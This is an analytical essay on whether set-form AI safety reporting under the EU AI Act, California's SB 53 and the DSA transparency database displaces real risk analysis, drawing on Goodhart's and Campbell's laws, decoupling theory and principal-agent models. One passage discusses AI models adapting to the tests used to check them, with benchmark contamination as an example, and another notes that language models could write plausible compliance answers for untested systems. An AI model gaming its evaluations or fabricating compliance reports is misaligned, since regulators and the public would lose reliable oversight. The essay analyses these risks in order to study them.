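# When AI safety reporting forms become the target: do compliance fields displace risk analysis?

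## What compliance fields are and how a measure becomes a target

Laws and codes of practice on AI increasingly require developers to report on safety in a set form. A developer fills in a template, answers a questionnaire, places a model in a risk tier or files an incident report, and a regulator, a customer or the public reads the result. Lawmakers want developers to examine what their systems could do wrong, and they want outsiders to be able to check whether developers did so. A worry much older than AI is that people subject to such rules end up working on the form and neglecting what it is about.

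Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Its file contains the line "Risk of unfair treatment of older applicants: assessed. Residual risk: acceptable." Before writing that line, someone at the company should have worked out how age could affect the ranking (through graduation dates, say), run pairs of applications that differed only in those details, counted how often the older candidate ranked lower, decided what gap the company could defend, changed the software and run the test again. Someone could write the line in a minute without doing any of this work, which takes weeks and may produce an unwelcome result. A reader who has only the line can't tell whether the work was done.

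### Fields, formats and proxies

A compliance field is one defined item in a required report: a yes/no answer, a category, a number, a text box or a link to evidence. California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), requires the state's mechanism for reporting serious incidents to include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

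Some fields directly give readers the information they want. For example, the same law requires developers to publish each new model's release date and the languages it supports, and readers only need these entries to be correct. The law also requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Such a summary is a proxy, meaning something observable used in place of the thing one cares about. Readers care about how good the assessment was and, ultimately, how dangerous the model is. The worry about forms applies almost entirely to fields that are proxies.

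Structured reporting means reporting through set fields or headings, whether or not software can read them. Machine-readable reporting is a narrower category in which answers follow a fixed format, so software can extract and compare them without interpreting prose. For example, websites use a machine-readable file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists respect for such files among AI developers' copyright commitments. Very little safety reporting is machine-readable. Most of it consists of templates and PDFs, and few machine-readable formats exist for it. Evidence about how AI developers respond to reporting duties therefore concerns structured reporting, and predictions about machine-readable safety fields are extrapolations from it.

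### Who reports what to whom

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market. For high-risk systems, the central duty is to run a risk management system, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes as a "continuous iterative process" that lasts the product's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, estimates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, accounts for risks found through monitoring after the sale, and adopts measures until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It documents all this and shows, often by its own check, that the system meets the law, a procedure the Act calls conformity assessment. Providers of general-purpose models, which are usable for many tasks, can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of 2025. Signatories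 complete a Model Documentation Form and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. If a model is capable enough to be classed as one "with systemic risk", the signatory also sends the AI Office its general safety framework and, before release, a Safety and Security Model Report on that model's risks and safeguards. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

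California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and manage severe risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes the risk summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. A large developer that omits a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, or departs from its own framework faces a civil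 penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025).

ESG reporting is company reporting on environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the make-up of the board. Companies write it mainly for investors and the public. Some do so voluntarily and others because a law or a stock exchange requires it, and rating firms turn the answers into scores that fund managers use. It is a useful comparison for AI safety reporting because it is older and covers far more companies, so researchers have been able to compare firms that had to report with firms that did not. They can look for real effects, which are changes that a disclosure rule causes in what a firm does, rather than in what it reports. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because carbon dioxide emissions are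 a physical quantity that outsiders can estimate, while nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

### From Goodhart to Campbell

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference about the new practice of steering an economy by setting targets for the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. This happens in banking, according to a University of Cambridge page on the law, because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, so a rule aimed at one type pushes business into another. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure which becomes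 a target ceases to be a good measure.

Goodhart's own wording is more useful for compliance fields because it is about a correlation. Before any law required a risk table, a developer that published a careful one had probably thought about risk, since it had little other reason to make the effort. Once every developer must publish a table, careless developers publish them too, so a table becomes weaker evidence that its author has thought about risk. Read this way, Goodhart's law predicts only that the form becomes less informative. Careful developers may analyse risk exactly as they did before, so the claim that safety work gets worse needs further support.

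The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011). The law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

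Both halves of Campbell's claim appear in his example of police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that a department solves. Officers under pressure to raise the rate failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crimes, which made the rate misleading. The pressure also affected the courts. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which police could then count as solved. The researcher whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to that test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

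Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". His law also concerns numbers, while many compliance fields contain prose or a yes-or-no answer, so applying it to them is a reasonable extension that still needs its own evidence. The pressure he described arises when people use a measure to make decisions. He observed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, which had elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. By the same reasoning, developers have little reason to distort a safety form that no one acts on, or to complete it well.

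Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) apply the argument to AI oversight in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. They claim that the tests and categories used to check AI are part of the industry they check, so developers and models both adapt to them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it, and they argue that AI can go further because a model can adapt to a test without anyone intending it. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Gasser et al. extend the point to law, arguing that the AI Act's risk categories make a sprawling subject manageable for administrators, but that nobody should take them for a complete picture of harm.

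The argument is strongest for benchmarks. A person is usually responsible for what goes in a text box, and no training run optimises a model to fill it in well, so the pressure has to act through managers and staff, much as it did at Volkswagen. But many compliance fields contain test results, and such a field is no more reliable than the test behind it. Gasser and colleagues also hold that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure. Campbell was less sure, citing the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune, and wanted researchers to find out why.

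### Decoupling

Goodhart and Campbell both describe people chasing a score, but an organisation can also satisfy a rule formally while doing something else in practice. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, describes how organisations take on formal structures partly because governments, professions and the public expect them. These structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Because the rules often fit the work badly, organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Inspection weakens and is replaced by "a logic of confidence and good faith".

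Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, found a clear case of decoupling among large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Under outside pressure to show that they controlled their managers, companies adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried the programmes out, but at others actual spending had little to do with the formal programme.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. An AI developer could have either. If its framework promises that outside experts will test each model and it never brings them in, its practice doesn't match its policy. If the experts do run a test, but one that could not have revealed the danger, the company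 has kept its promise and learned nothing about that danger. An auditor who compares records with promises will catch only the first failure. Bromley and Powell list the diversion of resources away from an organisation's core goals among the consequences of the means–ends gap, which is close to the worry that safety forms displace risk analysis.

Neither gap proves bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some of the decoupling was intentional and some emerged without intent. Organisational signs are ambiguous too. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who took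 the creation of special units to handle auditors as a first sign of decoupling. A new compliance office at an AI company might fit that description, but it might also employ the only people there with time to think about risk.

### Four outcomes behind the word "box-ticking"

People who call a safety form a box-ticking exercise can mean different things, only some of which are harmful. The central harm here is displacement, which occurs when effort spent on the form leads a developer to do less risk analysis than it would have done without the form.

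| Effect of the form | Risk analysis, compared with no form | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts analysis | More | Tests that began because of a question on the form; decisions that changed as a result |
| Records analysis already done | The same | Dated work that is older than the entry, which summarises it |
| Adds paperwork | The same | Extra hours or new staff for the form, with the analysts' own work untouched |
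| Displaces analysis | Less | Analysts moved to drafting; tests dropped, or narrowed to what the fields cover |

A finished form can look the same in every row whether or not it displaced risk analysis. An engineer's complaint that the form takes time is weak evidence of displacement, since a form that prompts good analysis takes time too. Recording is also more useful than the term "box-ticking" suggests, because it lets a regulator see work that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

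The rows differ in the middle column, which no one can observe directly. Suppose a team spent 100 hours a month on risk analysis before a law took effect and now spends 80, with 20 going to the form. If managers would have cut the team to 60 hours without the law, the form saved 20 hours of analysis, even though the drop from 100 looks like displacement. Now suppose the team went from 100 hours to 120. If its newer and more capable models would have pushed it to 150 anyway, the form displaced 30 hours of analysis while the total rose. Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable in a field where the models change this quickly. Hours are also a crude measure, since a team can spend them all on the wrong risk.

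The best evidence would come from comparing similar developers, some that fill in the form and some that don't. Campbell discussed two ways to get such evidence. An authority can assign a programme by lottery, though administrators tend to resist this. Where a numerical cut-off decides who is included, researchers can compare cases just above and just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. SB 53 has such a cut-off, because only developers with revenue above $500 million must publish risk summaries. But very few companies train models large enough to fall under the law, and fewer still have revenue near the cut-off, so there are almost no cases to compare.

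In the text of SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Those companies would do a good deal of analysis and some reporting without the form, so the form might only record that work, or it might displace some of it. A developer that had published nothing has less analysis to displace and may benefit more from having to answer. The same law could therefore prompt analysis at one company and displace it at another, and an average across the two might show no effect.

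## Turning a safety duty into fields on a form

An authority that supervises hundreds of providers can't watch each one carry out the continuing risk management that Article 9 of the AI Act requires, so it relies on documents. Someone therefore has to decide which questions providers will answer and what kind of answer each question allows. A poorly designed form can hide good work or let a provider answer truthfully after doing very little.

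### One duty, five kinds of field

In the earlier example, a company's software ranks job applicants and may treat older people unfairly. A form could cover that risk with any of the fields below (the entries are invented).

| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Has the provider assessed the risk of unfair treatment by age? | Yes |
| Category | How large is the remaining risk? | Low |
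| Number | In what share of test pairs did the older candidate rank lower? | 57.5% |
| Text box | Why does the provider consider the remaining risk acceptable? | A paragraph of reasons |
| Link to evidence | Where is the test report? | A file reference with a date and software version |

Yes/no answers are the easiest to process. Software can go through a thousand files and list every provider that answered "no" or left a blank, and an authority can pursue a provider for falsely answering "yes" after doing nothing. But a truthful "yes" can cover very different amounts of work. A team that talked about age for an afternoon and a team that ran paired tests for six weeks give the same answer, and the discussion costs much less. Article 9 also describes repeated work, so a "yes" entered in March doesn't cover the version the company releases in June.

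A category lets the authority sort files, for example to find every recruitment tool whose provider rates the remaining risk as high. But it hides uncertainty, because a provider with strong evidence that the risk is low picks the same option as one that is guessing from hardly any data. Article 9 also lets a provider sell a system only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the options were "acceptable" and "unacceptable", every compliant provider with a system on the market would pick "acceptable", and readers would learn nothing from the answer.

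A form can also list the risks themselves. A provider working through a list of discrimination by age, sex and ethnicity may never check whether the software marks down people who took years off to care for a relative. The list helps careless providers catch risks they would have missed, but more careful providers may think they have finished once they reach the end of it. An "other" option helps only if the provider has already thought of another risk.

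A percentage on a form can look more exact than it is, because the entry is the same however many pairs were tested. Suppose the company ran its paired tests and the older candidate ranked lower in 57.5% of the pairs. If age made no difference, the figure should be close to 50%. With 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 62%, so chance is a poor explanation. With 40 pairs, it runs from about 42% to 73%, and the software may well treat both groups alike.

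A second box for the number of pairs would fix that. Choosing what to count is harder. If recruiters interview ten people, dropping from tenth place to eleventh ends an application, while dropping from third to fourth may not matter to the applicant. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the company chose a 60% limit before or after it saw the result.

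In a text box the company can explain its results. It might say that it removed graduation dates, that the gap shrank but did not disappear, and that it had too few applicants over 60 to be confident. It can also raise a risk that the form's designer never considered. The burden falls mostly on the reader, who has to work through the prose and may find that two providers have described tests too different to compare. Language models can now extract much of the information, so fixed formats are less of an advantage than they used to be. But the models can also write a plausible paragraph for a company that has run no tests.

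A link to evidence comes closest to the work itself. Software can check that the linked report exists and predates the release. A person still has to read and understand it, and it may cover an older version of the product or contain information that the company will share only with the authority. If nobody opens the link, it provides little more assurance than a "yes" answer.

Comparing several fields can reveal problems that no single field would show. In the table, the company rated the remaining risk "low" but also reported that older candidates ranked lower in 57.5% of pairs. There may be a good explanation, but an authority that sees both entries can ask the company how they fit together.

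### How existing templates choose

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source templates for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The templates mix factual fields with open questions. The dataset template, for instance, has fields for the number of instances, the origin of the data and the annotation procedure, and it also covers biases in the process that generated the data.

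Data, models and applications have separate templates. Each team documents its own part and refers to the other teams' documents for the rest. This avoids duplication, and the people who did the work describe it. At the recruitment company, the data team would describe the past applications, the model team would report test results, and the application team would explain how recruiters use the ranking.

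The age problem could run through all three. Perhaps the data contains few older hires, the model uses graduation dates, and recruiters read only the first page of results. Each team could fill in its own template accurately without anyone connecting these facts. The cross-references make it possible to connect them, and the application template is the natural place to do so, but someone still has to be responsible for doing it.

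A form records a single moment in the process that Article 9 describes. Lucaj and colleagues handle this problem well by treating each version of a document as a fixed record that nobody edits later, so a reader can reconstruct what a team knew at any point. From these records, an authority could see that the company found an age gap in March, changed the software in April and tested again in May. A form that staff keep overwriting would show only the final state.

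TechOps describes the difficulty of balancing detail against readability in documents that engineers, lawyers and managers all use. It argues that many existing templates give up technical depth for simplicity, and it recommends summaries that readers can expand for more detail. Its templates were refined with feedback from people in several companies and filled in for a dataset of skin tones, a model that picks out human silhouettes in photographs and a safety system for construction sites. The evaluation dealt with whether people could use the templates, but the question that matters for displacement is whether the templates led anyone to find a risk they would otherwise have missed.

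*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties for high-risk systems into things an assessor can check. It groups the duties under eleven headings, one of which is risk management, and breaks each heading into smaller requirements. It then links these requirements to two kinds of verification activity, controls, which concern processes such as governance and documentation, and tests, which measure how a system behaves.

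The balance between tests and controls varies a lot by subject. Buscemi and colleagues list seven activities for technical robustness, five of which are tests, and seven for human oversight, all of which are controls. One of these controls is to confirm that a human operator can take over from the system at any time. An assessor might do that by reading the manual or by timing an operator as they take over, but only the timed takeover would show whether oversight works under pressure.

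Some of the activities classed as tests can also be reduced to a yes/no answer. For example, the assessor is to determine "whether resilience has been tested through controlled fault injection", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how it copes. "Yes" would be a correct answer even if the system had failed every time. An assessor can record the results too, so the problem is less with the mapping than with how people might use it. But the mapping has turned a duty to control a risk into a question about whether someone ran a test, and a form built from the list could easily include only that question.

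Buscemi and colleagues say their breakdown is neither exhaustive nor definitive, and they allow for different ones depending on the sector and the risks. They also want authorities to be able to compare results across organisations. These aims conflict to some extent, because results are comparable only if organisations use roughly the same list, and a shared list is less likely to fit any one system well.

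### The fundamental rights questionnaire

Article 9 binds providers, while Article 27 places a related duty on some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Before first using a high-risk system, these deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, with an exception for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

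The AI Office published a draft template for this assessment on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through the assessment. Article 27(1), reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, has six elements. The table lists them with the places where an imaginary bank that scores loan applicants with AI might find its answers. The right-hand column is an inference.

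| What the deployer must set out | Where the bank could find the answer |
|---|---|
| The processes in which it will use the system | Its existing description of how it handles loans |
| How long and how often it will use the system | The contract and expected loan volumes |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Mostly its customer data, though guarantors and family members take more thought |
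| The specific risks of harm to those people | Partly the provider's information; the rest needs new analysis |
| How it will carry out human oversight | The provider's instructions for use |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Its existing complaints procedure |

The bank could fill in most of the form from documents it already has. This is useful because the authority gets the basic facts in one place and the bank doesn't have to rewrite them. Most of the analysis belongs in the answer about specific risks. But the bank could put nearly all its effort into the other five answers, write two general sentences about discrimination, and still produce a document that looks thorough. The last element covers what happens after harm has occurred. None of the six expressly requires the bank to explain what it changed to prevent the harm, or why it decided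 to go ahead.

Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on the market. They must do so from 2 December 2027 and update the information when it goes out of date. In similar cases, they may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has carried out. The AI Office also plans to turn the template into an automated online tool on the AI Act's information platform. If the tool stores each answer separately, authorities could search and compare thousands of assessments, although long answers would still be unstructured text.

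The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also gave deployers until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to try it on one of their own systems. It may select participants to balance sectors, sizes and countries. The trial should reveal confusing questions, but it can't show whether the template improves the analysis unless some deployers also assess their systems without it.

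The EU has alternatives to a mandatory template, and it has just chosen one for a related duty. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring their products after sale, and the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for it. The 2026 amendments replace that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The amending regulation lists as one benefit that each provider can fit its monitoring to its own organisation (Council of the European Union, 2026). The same argument would apply to a hospital and an insurer filling in the same rights questionnaire. But an authority receives the assessments from both, so it has more reason to want a single format for them than for monitoring plans, which stay with the provider.

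### Simplicity and its critics

The main objection is that a questionnaire encourages people to tick boxes. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the duty to a simple checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". ECNL's test for a good assessment is whether it informs the decision to deploy, rather than justifying one the organisation has already made. This test is hard for any form to meet, because the deployer can write the same answers before or after the decision.

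Before the template was written, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) recommended that the Commission publish guidance alongside the questionnaire and require assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who has it. It also wanted the Commission to stress that the main purpose is to prevent violations. The draft does come with an explanatory notice, which covers topics including who must carry out an assessment and when, and how the duty relates to the provider's.

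Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, argued in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) that a questionnaire is not enough on its own and that automating it doesn't solve the problem. He made a similar case to the people who would later help with the draft, at an expert meeting held by the EU's rights agency in October 2024. When discussing how to design the template, he stressed the importance of expert-based assessment, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025).

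The case for a simple form is that some deployers may lack the expertise to do without one. A small town that uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit may have no one on staff who has ever assessed an effect on fundamental rights. Without a template, it might write very little or pay a consultant to write a long report. A good set of questions gives it somewhere to start, and Article 27 describes the template as a way for deployers to comply "in a simplified manner".

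Forms can also get very long. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, runs to 64 pages. It combines the rights assessment with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. An organisation with a few overworked staff could spend all the time it has for the subject filling in those pages and have none left to analyse risks, which would be displacement in the strict sense.

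Some critics think the burden goes well beyond forms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's amendments, which lawmakers presented as simplification, mostly provided more time. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does let small and medium-sized companies meet parts of the quality management system requirement in a simplified way, but the same article of the law preserves their risk management duties under Article 9 in full. Lawmakers were trying to cut paperwork without cutting risk management, and whether that is possible depends on how much of the paperwork was useful.

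The two sides disagree less than they seem to. ECNL's guide and Mantelero's later advice to researchers both include questionnaires, but they object to treating the completed questionnaire as the whole assessment. Article 27 makes that easy, because the authority receives the filled-in template and won't normally see the discussion behind it. These are still predictions, since the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 and nobody has yet been able to compare deployers that used the official form with those that didn't.

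### Rating rights without adding them up

A different part of the Commission has published a method that relies less on description and more on ratings. Mantelero (2026) wrote *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* for researchers who apply for EU funding and for the panels that review the ethics of their projects. The document, dated May 2026, states in its opening pages that it is not official EU guidance, so no bank or town has to follow it. It is still the most detailed account from within the Commission of how someone might rate effects on rights, and Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

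*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a method in which researchers rate the risk to each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. They judge likelihood by how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity by how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right. The method doesn't use numeric scores or average the ratings across rights.

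Leaving out the numbers makes mathematical sense because the four levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. The choice of numbers can therefore change which system looks worse. Suppose system A poses a low risk to privacy and a very high risk to equal treatment, while system B poses a high risk to both. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, A averages 2.5 and B averages 3, so B looks worse. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 10, which keeps the same order, A averages 5.5 and B averages 4, so A looks worse.

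Averaging scores across rights would be a mistake even with a perfect scale. Someone refused a loan because of their ethnicity gains nothing from the bank keeping their data secure. In an average, good results on several rights can offset a terrible result on one, and a deployer could improve its score by adding a few rights that its system hardly touches. Mantelero had already argued in a 2024 article against using a single composite index for similar assessments.

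The drawback is that an authority can't rank a thousand systems from worst to best. It can still pull out every system with a "very high" rating for any right, which is nearly as useful. Taking the highest rating uses only the order of the levels, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers attached to them. The ratings do still depend on the assessor's judgement. To combine likelihood with severity, an assessor has to decide, for example, whether an unlikely but devastating harm counts as medium or high, and two honest assessors may disagree. Nobody else can tell which of them was right unless the reasons are recorded next to the rating.

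Mantelero also warns about categories, drawing on the data protection assessments that many organisations already carry out. These are supposed to cover risks to all of people's rights. But according to the passages that Rijo quotes, assessors pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, and they justify their final decisions in terms of data protection, which "largely obscures the rationale" concerning those other rights. This is close to the problem of the menu of risks, where people analyse what the headings name.

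That matters for the new template because Article 27 lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or paste in parts of it, where it already covers the same issues. This avoids duplicated work, but it also gives a busy deployer ready-made text about privacy for a form that is meant to cover much more, such as equal treatment and access to essential services.

Software for such ratings already exists. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop tool in October 2026 in which deployers rate four risk indicators for each affected right. A tool like this can make sure that nobody skips a right by accident, but a rating of "low" can't show how long the person who chose it spent on the question.

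### What happened when the fields were machine-readable

Most of these forms still depend on people reading prose. The EU has gone much further in turning content moderation reports into fields. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an online platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account to give the affected user a statement of reasons. Platforms above a certain size must also send these statements to the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection the Commission opened in September 2023.

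Platforms can use a web form, but the large ones connect their systems to the database and submit statements automatically. Each statement has fixed fields, such as the type of restriction, the kind of content, the legal or contractual ground, the category of violation, and whether the platform used automation to detect the content or decide what to do with it. Platforms describe the facts in free text. Anyone can download the data and compare platforms, which was nearly impossible before.

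*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency, but also that the database's design left platforms a great deal of discretion over how much they revealed. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms in nearly all the statements and illegal content in very few. One available category, "scope of platform service", is vague enough to fit almost any breach of a platform's terms, so researchers can count the entries under it but learn very little about why the platform acted.

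Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* reports that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure. Trujillo and colleagues partly blamed the structure itself, which didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report.

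These records arrived at a rate of about 3.5 million a day, so no one at a platform could have thought about each one. Instead, an engineer decides once how the company's internal codes translate into the official categories, and software applies that decision to millions of records. If the engineer picks a vague category or leaves a default value in place, that choice appears in every later record. The quality of the data depends on the effort put into this translation, which readers of the database never see.

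The fixed format did make the problems visible. Researchers could find contradictions across hundreds of millions of records because every platform had used the same fields and the records could be compared with the platforms' own reports. This would be much harder for Article 9. A moderation decision has already happened, and the platform has a log of it. An entry such as "risk of unfair treatment by age: low" is a judgement about what software will do to future applicants, and an authority checking it would have to read the test report or rerun the test.

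## Predicting where a developer's effort will go

A company knows how much time it spent studying a risk and how much it spent making the file look good, but the authority sees only the file. Economists have long studied this kind of arrangement, mostly among employees, teachers and doctors. Their models give fairly specific predictions about when a form will increase risk analysis and when it will reduce it.

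### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever was on the test. Earlier models couldn't capture the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task.

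In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it, but the principal can't observe the agent's effort directly. The agent divides effort among several tasks, only some of which produce a measurable result. In the simplest version, the burden on the agent depends on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. The agent works on each task until the reward for a little more effort equals the added burden. If the principal raises the reward for a measured task, the agent moves effort there from the unmeasured ones, even if those are worth more.

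Agents in this model also do some work without reward, because they like working up to a point. A safety form could displace this unrewarded work. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner hires a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure and whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time, because a bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into punctuality.

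The builder's tasks compete for the same hours, but tasks can also help each other, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula covers both cases. Call the measured task 1 and the unmeasured task 2. The best reward for task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂),

scaled down for measurement error and the agent's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 becomes more costly as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much work on task 1 adds to that cost. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the principal should reward task 1 less, or even not at all. If it is negative, they are complements, and rewarding task 1 also produces more of task 2.

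Health care provides some tests of the model, because authorities there have rewarded or published only some measures of quality. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that when American nursing homes had to publish quality scores, the reported measures improved and the unreported ones got worse. It found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality overall, which suggests that they shifted effort from the unreported measures to the reported ones.

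British family doctors had larger sums at stake, since a bonus scheme introduced in 2004 initially provided 20–25% of their practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review, reported on 19 measures of care that never earned a bonus. After one year, the typical measure was at the level earlier trends predicted, and after three years it was 1.9 percentage points below it. The difference is modest and comes from a single study. But if displacement takes that long to appear, the first year of frontier developers' compliance may be too early to find it.

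### When a score can reward real work

Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strongly to reward a measured task. A form's designer also needs to know whether any way of scoring the answers would make analysis worthwhile for the developer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a scoring rule exists. In their model, an evaluator sees several features of an agent's work, such as exam and homework marks, and combines them into a score that never falls when a feature improves. The agent has a fixed amount of effort and wants the highest score.

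If the agent could replace an hour of the desired activity with less than an hour of other activities and do at least as well on every feature, no scoring rule can get the agent to choose the desired activity. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features can.

In their classroom example, an hour of studying raises both the exam mark and the homework mark by 2 units. An hour of cheating raises only the exam mark, by 3 units, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 3. Studying is slower at improving either mark alone, but replacing an hour of it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore make studying the best choice.

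The same condition applies to a form. Let aᵢ be what an hour of analysis adds to field i, and bᵢ what an hour of polishing that field adds. Polishing here means improving how an answer looks without learning anything about the risk. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) uses the term "window dressing" for effort of this kind, which improves the signal but not the thing it stands for. If staff have to polish each field separately, a scoring rule can induce analysis only when

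a₁/b₁ + a₂/b₂ + … ≥ 1.

If the form has one field and polishing is three times as productive as analysis, the sum is 1/3 and no scoring rule works. With four such fields that all improve with the same analysis, the sum is 4/3 and a suitable rule exists. At the company that sells recruitment software, a single round of paired tests could supply the measured gap between age groups, its margin of error, the list of changes made and the evidence file. Faking all four consistently takes longer than faking one, although a language model might produce four consistent fake answers at once. If an hour of polishing improved every field at once, the ratio would return to 1/3 however many fields the form had.

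Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the scoring rule secret prevents this for long, because people can infer a rule from the decisions it produces, and insiders learn it first. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) studied people who want to pass a test without knowing exactly how it works. They found that uncertainty pushes people towards features that they expect to matter a lot and are confident about. A developer that doesn't know how an authority weighs its answers might therefore complete every field, since that certainly counts, and put less effort into an unusual test that the reader may ignore.

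### A worked example

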